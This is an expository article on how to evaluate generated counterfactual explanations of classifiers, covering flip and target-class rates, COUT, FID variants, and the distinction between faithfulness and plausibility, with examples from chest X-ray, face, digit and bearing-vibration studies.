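# Evaluating generated explanations of a classifier against the classifier's decision and the real data

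## What a generated explanation has to satisfy

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort faces into smiling and not smiling, loan applications into approved and refused, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for each category but no reason for it. One way to look for the reason is to alter the input and see how the probability changes. In a generative explanation, another model alters the input, and the explanation is the new input, or a series of new inputs, which a person can compare with the original.

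Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, built explanations of this kind for a network that estimates the probability of each of 14 findings in a chest X-ray. One of the findings is cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Radiologists can measure it with the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates disease. Suppose the network gives an X-ray a probability above 0.8 for cardiomegaly. Their system redraws the X-ray in steps, lowering the target probability each time, until the network no longer reports an enlarged heart. Across the evaluation set, the ratio fell when the system moved the network's output from diseased to healthy and rose when it moved the output the other way (p < 0.0001 in both directions). Singla and colleagues took this as evidence that the network uses clinically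 relevant information.

The query is the X-ray at the start of the series, and the explained classifier is the network under examination. The generator is the model that redraws the X-ray. It has learned what X-rays look like from a large collection of real ones. What it has learned approximates the data distribution, a function that gives high density to images like the ones hospitals take and almost none to static or to a chest with two hearts. The counterfactual is the image at the end of the series, which is realistic but on the other side of the classifier's decision.

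The older alternative is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the decision. It shows where the evidence is but not what about that area matters. In the same study, 12 radiology residents saw saliency maps that highlighted parts of the heart but not its edge, and one wrote, "Not sure how it gauges not looking at the border". In 57% of responses, the residents picked the redrawn series as the most helpful kind of explanation.

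### Generators

Most of the literature uses one of three kinds of generator. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (its latent code) and one that rebuilds the image from that list. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, so it can produce a new image starting from pure noise.

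*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* used a simple autoencoder to exaggerate or reduce the features behind a chest X-ray prediction, and the cardiomegaly system above is a GAN. Both choices are now dated, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid shift toward diffusion models and the related flow-matching models. The system in that paper changes one component of the representation inside a large, fixed image model, then uses a diffusion decoder to turn the result into a picture. It is up to 2,000 times faster than the previous state of the art.

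Searching through a generator, instead of changing pixels directly, helps keep the explanation realistic. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this in two dimensions, with all the real data points on a parabola and a straight line separating the two classes. A search that may move anywhere in the plane can cross the line where no data exist, but a search through the generator's latent codes has to follow the parabola, so it crosses where real examples could be. The parabola is an example of a data manifold, the thin set of realistic inputs within the far larger space of possible ones. For images, that space contains every arrangement of pixels, and nearly all of them look like static.

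### The formal requirements

The classifier being explained must give the intended output on a generated explanation (agreement), and the explanation must be likely under the distribution of real data (data consistency). *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) states both as properties of an explainer function I(x, δ), which takes a query x and a desired change δ in the classifier's probability f and returns a new image. The paper adds a third property that ties the new image to the query.

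- Data consistency: I(x, δ) lies on the data manifold and looks realistic beside real samples.
- Compatibility with the classifier: f(I(x, δ)) ≈ f(x) + δ.
- Self-consistency: I(x, 0) = x, and I(I(x, δ), −δ) = x. Asking for no change returns the query, and reversing a change restores it.

Each property has its own penalty in training. A discriminator penalises unrealistic images, a divergence term penalises any difference between the desired probability and the classifier's output, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison penalises failure to reconstruct the query image.

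The compatibility property requires the classifier's output to shift by about δ, which is stricter than requiring the label to change. If f(x) is 0.9 and δ is −0.3, the classifier should output about 0.6 on the new image, which is still a positive diagnosis. Users can therefore vary δ gradually and interpret the intermediate images as well as the last one.

Without self-consistency, an explanation could look real and get the right answer from the classifier but still be useless. For example, a generator could respond to every diseased X-ray with the same textbook picture of a healthy chest, which would reveal nothing about the particular patient. Self-consistency is hard to achieve in medical images. In their 2021 system, Singla and colleagues added a penalty for losing objects such as pacemakers, since a missing pacemaker suggests a different patient. Even with this penalty, their detector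 found the pacemaker again in only 52% of explanations, compared with 40% with an ordinary pixel penalty. Both figures are rough because the detector was only 80% accurate.

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, turned the requirements into a definition with thresholds. A synthetic example x′ is a counterfactual for the query x and a target class t if it meets all of these conditions:

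- Closeness: d(x′, x) ≤ r, where d is a distance that the user chooses and r is a limit on it.
- Validity: on x′ the classifier gives t a higher probability than it gives any other class.
- Density: p(x′) ≥ ε, where p is the density of the real data and ε is a minimum.

Validity is agreement under another name, and the density condition is data consistency. Closeness does the work that self-consistency does for Singla and colleagues.

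An adversarial example is an input with a small, often invisible alteration that changes a classifier's answer without meaningfully changing the content. Vaeth and colleagues define it by the same closeness and validity conditions as an explanation, but with p(x′) ≤ ε in place of p(x′) ≥ ε.

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed finding a counterfactual x′ by minimising λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′), where y is the desired output and λ weights reaching it against staying close to the original input x. The formula has no term for the density of the real data, so an adversarial example solves it just as well. This does little harm in a table with few columns, where the solution may be that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. But an image has thousands of pixels, and tiny changes spread across them can flip a classifier's decision.

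The definition of an adversarial example includes no condition on whether a person can see the change. Vaeth and colleagues rely on the density condition for this, because they think invisible tampering pushes an image out of the data distribution. That may not always happen, since classifiers also respond erratically to small changes among realistic images, as Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. An example could therefore meet all the conditions and still exploit one of these erratic responses.

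Nobody can compute p(x′) for real X-rays, so Vaeth and colleagues substitute the generator's own distribution. They search the images the generator can produce for the one that maximises λ·f(t | x′) − d(x′, x), where f(t | x′) is the probability the classifier gives to t. Data consistency then holds only as far as the generator has learned the data correctly.

The same framework includes affirmative examples, which are counterfactuals to a counterfactual. An affirmative example is realistic and close to the counterfactual, but in the query's original class. If the query is a face without glasses, the counterfactual shows the face with glasses and the affirmative example shows it without them, though it need not be the original photograph. This gives the user a second comparison in which the glasses and the label change together. Other methods generate prototypes, which stay in the original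 class and increase the classifier's confidence in it.

### Rewarding both at once

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, trained the generator g itself on a score that combines the two aims:

C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

The symbols α and β stand for two groups of latent factors that control what the generator produces. Y is the classifier's output and X is the real data. C is the mutual information between α and Y, or how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. D measures how closely the distribution of generated samples matches that of the real data, and λ sets its weight. Training on the sum pushes α to capture whatever the classifier responds to and leaves the remaining variation in the data to β.

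For example, suppose the data form a round Gaussian cloud and the classifier splits it with a flat boundary. The best α then moves samples straight across the boundary, and β moves them parallel to it, which does not change the output.

Without D, the factors could describe combinations that never occur. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan if he had made a negative number of late payments. Adding D to C protects D less than requiring a minimum value would, though, because a large gain in C can offset a loss in D. To address this, they set the weights in steps. They first fit the data with β alone and record the value of D. Then they convert factors from β to α one at a time, raising λ after each conversion until D approaches its earlier value, and stop when C no longer grows.

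High mutual information means that changing α tends to change the classifier's output, but it does not guarantee a particular output for any given image. The classifier may still not label an altered X-ray "healthy", so agreement has to be checked for each example. Mutual information in general measures correlation, and it measures causal influence here only if the assumed structure, with independent latent factors, is correct.

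### What a user concludes when a requirement fails

Meeting both requirements is difficult, although either is easy to meet alone. A generator that returns the query unchanged produces a realistic image, and a few gradient steps on the pixels will often flip the classifier's decision without visibly changing the image. The 2021 chest X-ray study contains examples of every combination of meeting and failing the two requirements.

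Singla and colleagues compared their system with xGEM, Joshi and colleagues' autoencoder method, and with CycleGAN, a pair of GANs that translates images from one group to another without using a classifier. They measured agreement with the classifier by the flip rate, the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the decision as intended, counting a flip only if the classifier's probability moved by more than 0.8. They measured realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images, where lower means more alike. They rescaled the FID scores so that CycleGAN's, the lowest, equals 1.

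| Method and finding | Flip rate | FID, healthy made diseased | FID, diseased made healthy | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, cardiomegaly | 0.91 | 4.3 | 2.4 | agrees, fairly realistic |
| xGEM, cardiomegaly | 0.91 | 12.5 | 5.6 | agrees, unrealistic |
| CycleGAN, cardiomegaly | 0.43 | 1 | 1 | realistic, mostly does not agree |
| xGEM, edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.66 | 5.0 | 3.5 | unrealistic, and a third do not agree |

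Explanation methods aim for the case in the top row. Even there, 9% of attempts fail. Realism is also a matter of degree, since the images are further from real X-rays than CycleGAN's are.

When an example agrees with the classifier's decision but is unrealistic, the user draws a conclusion about real data that the example doesn't support. Autoencoders like the one in xGEM tend to produce blurry images. A user who sees a blurred chest X-ray labelled healthy could conclude that the classifier treats crisp edges as a sign of disease in patients, when the evidence concerns images that no X-ray machine produces. An adversarial example changes the label without visibly changing the image, so the user may wrongly infer that the size of the heart is irrelevant to the classifier.

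The opposite failure is an image that looks right but doesn't change the classifier's decision, which is harder to notice. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, trained an ordinary CycleGAN to translate between X-rays with and without pneumonia, and only 37.75% of its images changed the decision of the classifier they wanted to explain. When they added a penalty for images that left the decision unchanged, the figure rose to 94.68%. The ordinary CycleGAN had learned how the two groups of X-rays differ, which may not be how the classifier tells them apart. A user who saw a cloudy lung become clear would take the cloudiness to be the classifier's reason, although in most cases the classifier kept its diagnosis. Mertes and colleagues note that such translations would change a perfect classifier's decision but might not explain it, since even a perfect classifier could ignore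 some of the features that define the class.

Realism alone can still impress people. The radiology residents rated CycleGAN's images higher than those of Singla and colleagues for looking like a chest X-ray (4.55 against 4.24 on a five-point scale), but lower for showing changes related to cardiomegaly (2.83 against 3.46). Some residents saw no change at all in CycleGAN's images, so part of its excellent FID comes from leaving the query image almost unchanged.

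An example that fails both checks supports no conclusion about the classifier or real patients. A user may still read a smudge in it as a symptom, but both checks would flag the example.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the several meanings of fidelity

An explanation can meet both requirements and still misrepresent the classifier. If the altered X-ray has a smaller heart and slightly different contrast, either change could have flipped the classifier's decision. In the 2021 study, 17 responses about the new system's images mentioned changes in density or contrast settings that have no bearing on heart size. Singla and colleagues suggested that the classifier might have learned a shortcut. But the generator might also have added these changes even if the classifier doesn't use them, and the flip alone can't distinguish the two cases.

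The property in doubt here is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what the classifier has learned and relies on. Plausibility is the degree to which a person finds the explanation believable. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes the two because an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without reflecting the computations that produced the output.

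After seeing a diagnosis with no explanation, the residents indicated in 23 of 72 responses that they understood it, either because it was correct or because they assumed the network reasoned as they did. One wrote, "Assume the AI measured the CT ratio and diagnosed accordingly". A picture of a shrinking heart would confirm that belief whether or not the network had measured the ratio.

Data consistency differs from both because it compares the example with real data, without human judgment. It can conflict with faithfulness when a separate generator makes the example realistic. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) argues that such explanations may look sensible to people because the generator has learned the data well, even though the classifier has not. The paper's own method uses only the classifier's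 properties, so its explanations are no more plausible than the classifier allows. Bender and colleagues (2025) similarly wrote that a low-quality counterfactual that clearly reveals the features in use is more useful than a beautiful one that does not. They objected to treating image quality as the goal, but their method still maintains data consistency by running every image through a diffusion model.

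Papers use the word "fidelity" in two senses. Vaeth and colleagues use it to mean the likelihood of an example under the data distribution, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues similarly use "data fidelity" for the match between generated and real samples. Bender and colleagues use it to mean describing what the model does, which requires a change that could occur in practice and a strong response from the classifier. An image can satisfy one sense and fail the other. When Vaeth and colleagues removed the classifier from their search, the resulting images scored best on fidelity in their sense but often failed to flip the decision, which would rule them out under Bender and colleagues' sense.

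Work on other problems uses "fidelity" in further senses. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), on explanations for graph classifiers, measures fidelity as the share of counterfactuals that are not adversarial. It also tests whether most of an example's close neighbours fall in the new class too. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies training methods that use explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts. It defines fidelity as how well an explanation captures the model's current decision process, which is faithfulness in the sense above. In its experiments, plausible explanations did not always have high fidelity, and one training method made models more robust to shortcuts but lowered the fidelity of their explanations.

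There is no single agreed measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight measures for methods that score the importance of input features. Some test whether the scores predict how the output changes, some test whether altering the important features changes the output, and some test whether the output stays the same when only the unimportant features change.

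## Checking the classifier's answer on the generated example

To check agreement, an evaluator runs the final example, meaning the file the user will see, through the explained classifier again and records the output. Most generators work in decimal numbers, but a saved picture has whole-number brightness levels and often a different size. Rounding or resizing can undo a small change, so an example that crossed the decision boundary inside the generator may be back on its original side in the saved file.

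*Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (Alavi, Shojaeinasab et al., 2026) presents two methods, one of which includes this check. That method alters a vibration recording from a machine bearing in small steps. After each step, it clips the signal to a valid range and then computes the classifier's probability for the clipped signal. The other method, a GAN, generates each signal in a single pass without checking the result, so some of its signals miss the requested probability.

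For each attempt, the evaluator should record the classifier's output on the query, the output the explanation was meant to produce, and the classifier's output on the generated example. The explanation starts from the classifier's decision on the query, which may differ from the true label. If the classifier already classifies a diseased X-ray as healthy, there is no diseased decision to flip, and the evaluator should drop that query before the run starts.

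### Flips, targets and confidence

With two classes, the flip rate also measures how often examples reach the intended class, because an example that leaves one class must enter the other. With ten classes, the classifier may label a handwritten 4 as a 7 after it was altered to become a 9. The decision has changed, but the user still doesn't know what would make the classifier label the digit as a 9.

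The target-class rate counts only the examples that land in the requested class. Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, define it as

Val = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x′ₙ) = c′]

where N is the number of counterfactuals, c′ is the requested class, and the bracket counts 1 when the classifier f assigns example x′ₙ to c′ and 0 otherwise. The flip rate suits two-class problems and methods that promise only to leave the original class. An explanation that names a destination needs the target-class rate. Two of the older methods in Khorram and Li's comparison, CEM and CVE, aim for whichever other class scores highest, so the comparison required modified versions that accept a named target.

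A probability of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99 in both rates. Target-class confidence reflects the difference because it averages the probability that the classifier gives the requested class across all attempts. It is most useful when the rates are too high to separate the methods, which is now common. *CounterFlow* (2026), which describes a flow-matching generator, reports a target-class rate of 99.6% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on animal photographs and found flip rates between 92% and 98%.

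Low confidence isn't always a fault. A method that searches for the smallest change that alters the decision will stop just past the boundary, where the classifier only slightly favors the new class. Confidence is a fair basis for ranking methods only if they are all designed to go equally far past the boundary.

### Requested against obtained probability

Some explanations are meant to change the classifier's output by a specified amount, such as the shift δ in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, as well as to change the label. To check whether the output moved by the requested amount, Singla and colleagues took queries from across the probability range, requested a series of shifts for each, and plotted the requested probability against the one the classifier gave. If every request succeeds, the points lie on the diagonal. The match was almost perfect for a classifier of young and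 old faces, and weaker for smiling and for enlarged hearts.

A steadily rising curve, which Singla and colleagues took as a sign of consistency, can still depart from the diagonal. If requests for 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 produce classifier outputs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the curve rises throughout, but a user who asked for a mild change gets a drastic one. The generator also receives each request as one of several equal probability bins, so it can't distinguish two requests in the same bin.

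Enforcing agreement made the generated examples less realistic. On the young/old task, the overall FID was 44.9 without the penalty for missing the requested probability, and rose to 53.4, 62.4 and 71.2 with penalty weights of 1, 10 and 100.

An average curve can also hide scatter. When Alavi and colleagues requested a fault probability of 0.5 from their GAN, the signals they kept averaged 0.498. But the average absolute distance from the target was 0.052, and only 62% of the signals came within 0.05 of it. A plot should therefore show individual points or include the average absolute distance.

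The bearing study also raises a problem with the middle of the plot. Alavi and colleagues cut recordings from healthy and faulty bearings into windows of 256 measurements and averaged the outputs of ten kinds of network to get a fault probability. They then used each method to generate 500 signals at each requested probability of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The step-by-step method, which minimises a version of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's formula, came within 0.05 of the target every time.

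Real bearing signals rarely score near 0.5. In the first of the two datasets, from Case Western Reserve University, only 108 of 13,580 real windows (0.8%) scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The step-by-step method generated more than four times that many signals at 0.5. In the second dataset, from Paderborn University, 9.6% of real windows scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the classifier's output varies continuously and a continuous path connects a signal scoring below 0.5 to one scoring above it, then some signal on the path scores exactly 0.5, by the intermediate value theorem. But that signal need not resemble anything a bearing produces. Alavi and colleagues caution that such signals may be closer to adversarial examples than to real borderline faults. A histogram of the classifier's outputs on real data, drawn beside the plot, shows which requested probabilities carry this risk.

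### COUT

Two counterfactuals can end at the same probability although one depends on a few decisive pixels and the other on changes all over the image. Khorram and Li designed the Counterfactual Transition score, or COUT, to tell them apart. It takes the following steps:

1. Subtract the query from the counterfactual, take the absolute difference at each pixel, and rescale the differences to run from 0 to 1.
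2. Sort the pixels by this difference, largest first.
3. Starting from the query, copy pixels from the counterfactual in that order, in T batches. Call the image after t batches x(t), so that x(0) is the query and x(T) is the counterfactual.
4. After each batch, record the classifier's probability for the old class c and the new class c′.
5. For each of the two classes, compute the area under the curve of its probability: AUPC = (1/T) · Σ ½[f(x(t)) + f(x(t+1))], summed from t = 0 to T − 1.
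6. Average each area over all the images, then subtract: COUT = AUPC(c′) − AUPC(c).

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is high when the first few batches are enough to raise the classifier's probability for the new class and lower its probability for the old one.

This invented example has two counterfactuals that turn a 4 into a 9, with T = 4. Where the two probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability of other digits.

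| Batches copied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual A, probability of 9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Counterfactual A, probability of 4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual B, probability of 9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Counterfactual B, probability of 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.65 |

The area for A's new class is [(0 + 0.6)/2 + (0.6 + 0.8)/2 + (0.8 + 0.9)/2 + (0.9 + 1.0)/2]/4 = 2.8/4 = 0.70. COUT is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 for A and 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35 for B. Both flip the decision with a final confidence of 1.0, but B flips it only after nearly all of its changes are made.

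On MNIST, Khorram and Li's own method, C3LT, scored 0.948. CEM and CVE scored −0.253 and −0.557 because they often failed to raise the classifier's score for the new class. These results are now mainly of historical interest because C3LT performs worst overall in the MNIST comparison in *CounterFlow*.

COUT relies on intermediate images that are patchworks of two pictures and may look like nothing in the training data. Zaher and colleagues also object that the pixel curves can look good even when the change is adversarial. They replaced the curves with the rise in the classifier's raw score for the target class divided by the size of the change in the last layer before the output. They kept the name COUT, but the new quantity is not capped at 1, so their best method's score of 0.43 cannot be compared with C3LT's 0.948.

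### Errors that spoil the check

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier of named concepts, such as "smiling", into a diffusion model. It reports a flip rate of 0.9788 for its method and 0.9984 for an earlier one, L-DVCE, both measured with an external classifier. The flip rate here is how often the external classifier detects the requested attribute. It measures agreement with the classifier being explained only if the two are the same classifier. For example, a classifier that judges smiles by the eyes could keep its answer when a generator redraws the mouth, while a different classifier detects a smile.

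A separate model is appropriate when the question is only about the image. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines "effectiveness" as the error between the attribute value requested for an image and the value a separate predictor predicts from the image, which tests whether the generator followed the request. A second classifier can also help expose adversarial changes, but its answer can't replace that of the classifier being explained.

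Even with the right classifier, a low flip rate may be due to the generator. When Oueslati and colleagues requested beards on female faces, L-DVCE had a flip rate of 0.7483 and their own method had a rate of 0.0127. Their generator had learned that the combination is rare in the training photographs, so it left the faces mostly unchanged. They consider this a strength because it avoids implausible images. But the 0.0127 is almost no evidence of how the classifier responds to beards, because the classifier rarely received a face with one.

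**Leaving out failed attempts.** Some searches never return an example, and some evaluators discard examples that end up far from the target. If the flip rate then covers only the remainder, a method can gain by failing on hard queries. Suppose two methods each attempt 500 queries:

| | Attempts | Examples returned | Flips | Flips ÷ returned | Flips ÷ attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 500 | 300 | 285 | 95% | 57% |
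| Method B | 500 | 500 | 425 | 85% | 85% |

A scores higher if failures are excluded from the denominator, but B scores clearly higher if they are included. Comparing both methods on only the 300 queries that A completed wouldn't solve the problem, since those are probably the easy ones. Khorram and Li likewise averaged over only the queries for which every method returned an example, because the searches in CEM and CVE sometimes failed to converge.

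Alavi and colleagues removed every signal more than 0.25 from the requested probability and computed the success rate on the rest. They listed the removed signals separately and told readers to consider the two numbers together. In the worst case, a request for 0.25 on the Case Western data, they removed 77 of the GAN's 500 signals, and 50.1% of the other 423 succeeded. Over all 500 attempts, the success rate is about 42%. They removed none of the step-by-step method's signals, so its success rate remains 100%.

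A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the bearings it scores at 0.7 are faulty. Many modern networks are not calibrated. Alavi and colleagues did not measure calibration, and they advise reading an output of 0.5 as a sign that the classifier is uncertain about the signal, not as a 50% chance of a fault.

The difference seems to matter in their results. Nearly half of the Case Western windows scored between 0.1 and 0.2. If those scores were calibrated, 10% to 20% of these windows would come from faulty bearings that the classifier labels healthy. These mistakes alone would put its error rate at roughly 5% to 10%, but its test accuracy was 99%.

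Calibration also affects comparisons between classifiers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This changes target-class confidence and COUT but not flip rates or target-class rates, because the class with the highest score stays the same. A difference in confidence between two classifiers may therefore come from their scaling alone.

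### Why high agreement says little alone

Khorram and Li included a standard adversarial attack in their comparison. Its target-class rate was 0.998 on MNIST and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. C3LT's rates were 0.999 and 1.0. They concluded that relying on this rate alone can mislead. COUT distinguished the two methods on MNIST, at 0.471 for the attack and 0.948 for C3LT. However, this attack was fairly crude and changed the average pixel about three times as much as C3LT did.

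Other perturbations are invisible. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based searches for image counterfactuals tend to produce them. A search for a counterfactual explanation can even use the same steps as an adversarial attack. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from a standard attack, which repeatedly nudges the pixels to get the classifier to predict the target class. To make the result a meaningful explanation, they add a diffusion model that filters out noise and a penalty for changing features that merely correlate with the label.

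Using a generator doesn't remove the problem. REVISE searches a generator's latent codes while penalising distance in pixels. It had the highest flip rate in Zaher and colleagues' comparison, 98%, but the lowest score on their version of COUT, and they classed all the REVISE images they displayed as adversarial examples. Their own method had a flip rate of 95%, so ranking by flip rate would have put REVISE above it.

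A classifier may even give the intended answer on a badly degraded image. Oueslati and colleagues ran a face detector on the L-DVCE images, and it found no face in 3.84% of them. The external classifier's decision flipped on 99.84% of images, so if both figures cover the same images, at least 3.68% flipped the decision without containing a detectable face.

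## Measuring whether the example resembles real data

A face detector can reject an image with no face in it, but it will accept a face with smeared teeth or plastic-looking skin. Checking data consistency requires a finer comparison with real data. Some measures give one score to a whole set of generated examples. Users can compare two generators with that score, but they can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular X-ray. Other measures score each example separately.

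The evaluator also has to choose whether to compare the example with the whole dataset or only with the target class. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts house prices. The owner of a house valued below £500,000 wants to know what would raise it above that figure, and the explanation adds bedrooms without adding floor area. The altered house still resembles houses in general, because only one feature has changed. But it doesn't resemble the houses valued above £500,000, because its floor area is still typical of a cheaper house.

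Formal definitions also differ on which distribution to use. Vaeth and colleagues require p(x′) ≥ ε under the distribution of all the data, while *CounterFlow* uses only the target class's distribution, which is a stricter test for the altered house.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID compares two sets of images in three steps:

1. Run every image through Inception V3, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, and record the activations of a late layer as the image's features. The standard version records 2,048 of them.
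2. For each set, compute the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. Compute FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

With a single feature, Σ is just the variance σ². The second term becomes σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂, so the formula simplifies to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

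Suppose the queries have a mean of 0 on this feature and real images of the target class have a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A generator that returns every query unchanged scores (0 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0 against the queries, which is a perfect score even though the images explain nothing. Against the target class, the same images score (0 − 4)² + (1 − 1)² = 16.

An evaluator might instead compare the generated images with a pool of both classes in equal numbers. The pool has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5 (1 within each class plus 4 between them), so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The table gives the scores of three generated sets, each with a standard deviation of 1:

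| Generated set | FID to the queries | FID to the target class | FID to both classes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries returned unchanged (mean 0) | 0 | 16 | 5.5 |
| Images halfway between the classes (mean 2) | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Images that match the target class (mean 4) | 16 | 0 | 5.5 |

The unchanged queries score the same as perfect counterfactuals against the pool. The halfway images score best, although real images are scarcer halfway between the classes than at the centre of either class. FID uses only means and covariances, so it doesn't capture the gap between the two clusters that the real data form.

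FID also ignores which query each example came from. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) point out in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* that a good generator could therefore get a low FID with realistic images unrelated to the queries.

### Split, target-class and robust-feature FID

Researchers have usually computed FID between the queries and the counterfactuals made from them. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) argue that this biases the score, because a counterfactual shares most of its pixels with its own query. They propose **split FID (sFID)**, which divides the dataset into two parts, generates counterfactuals for one part and computes FID against the other. They repeat this ten times and take the mean. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a version that takes less computation. It splits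 the dataset once, computes FID between each half's counterfactuals and the other half, and averages the two results.

Using sFID, the corrected version of FID, can reverse a ranking. ACE, a method by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, makes an adversarial change to an image and then uses a diffusion model to make that change realistic. When they changed the apparent age of celebrity faces, the unrefined images, some with visible artefacts, had a better FID than a version that had gone through the full diffusion process (3.93 against 4.23). The unrefined images had a worse sFID (6.71 against 6.20).

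Comparisons between methods are less stable, so an sFID copied from another paper is a poor baseline. When Qiao and colleagues changed smiles on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity photographs, ACE had a better FID than the older diffusion method DiME (5.9 against 15.8) but a worse sFID (38.20 against 26.79). In the original ACE paper, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie tested the same task, and both versions of ACE beat DiME on sFID too, with 20.2 and 22.0 against 27.7. The two runs of ACE evidently differed, since it flipped only 77.5% of decisions for Qiao and colleagues and at least 95% in the original paper.

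Split FID does not address the choice of class. In the one-feature example, if one half of the queries were returned unchanged, that half would still score close to 0 against the other, because both halves come from the same population.

*CounterFlow* addresses this by computing two distances. Target-class FID compares the counterfactuals with real images of the requested class and measures realism. Source-class FID compares them with real images of the original class and measures how far they have moved from it. The unchanged queries in the example score 0 on source-class FID, but their target-class FID of 16 shows that they differ from real images of the requested class. Counterfactuals also no longer gain an unfair advantage from pixels they share with their queries, because the queries aren't among the target-class images.

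On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, *CounterFlow* reports a target-class FID of 62.54 and a source-class FID of 117.03 for its own method. Khorram and Li's C3LT scored 115.04 and 153.41. The *CounterFlow* images were thus closer than C3LT's to both the target class and the source class.

Source-class FID is hard to interpret without the other score. In the example, a set that matches the target class perfectly would have a source-class FID of 16, so 0 is not the ideal. Source-class FID also describes the set as a whole, so pairing every counterfactual with the wrong query would not change it.

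Inception V3's features are poorly suited to handwritten digits, so for MNIST *CounterFlow* takes the features from the classifier it is explaining. This weakens the check because a change that fools the classifier can also shift its internal features towards the target class, in which case the realism score partly repeats the agreement test. A separately trained digit network would avoid this overlap. Changing the network also changes the scale of the scores, so the method's source-class FID of 3,224.54 on MNIST can't be compared with its 117.03 on CIFAR-10.

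**Robust-feature FID.** Even a separate network can have features that shift in response to tiny, meaningless changes. Zaher and colleagues therefore computed FID twice against real images of the target class, once with the standard network and once with a version trained to resist adversarial changes. The formula stayed the same. These are their results on animal photographs:

| Method | FID | Robust-feature FID |
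|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| PCG (Zaher and colleagues) | 8.3 | 9.1 |

All five methods search a generator's latent codes. VSGD follows the classifier's gradient with no penalty for distance, and the two RSGD methods adjust each step to the curvature of the generator's output. The two columns use different features, so a rise from 18.5 to 50.1 doesn't mean much alone, and comparing methods within each column is more useful. REVISE's score is 2.2 times PCG's on ordinary FID and 5.5 times on the robust version, and REVISE drops from fourth place to last.

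PCG has some advantage in this test because it builds its counterfactuals by keeping changes smooth in the features of another robust network. Part of its lead may come from the similarity between the two networks.

All of these variants need large sets of images. If two random samples of n images come from the same population and a feature has a variance of 1, the expected squared difference between the samples' means for that feature is 2/n, or 0.02 for n = 100. FID adds up these squared differences over every feature, so 2,048 such features would add about 41 to the score even though both samples come from the same population. Real Inception features don't all have a variance of 1, but small sets inflate the score in the same way.

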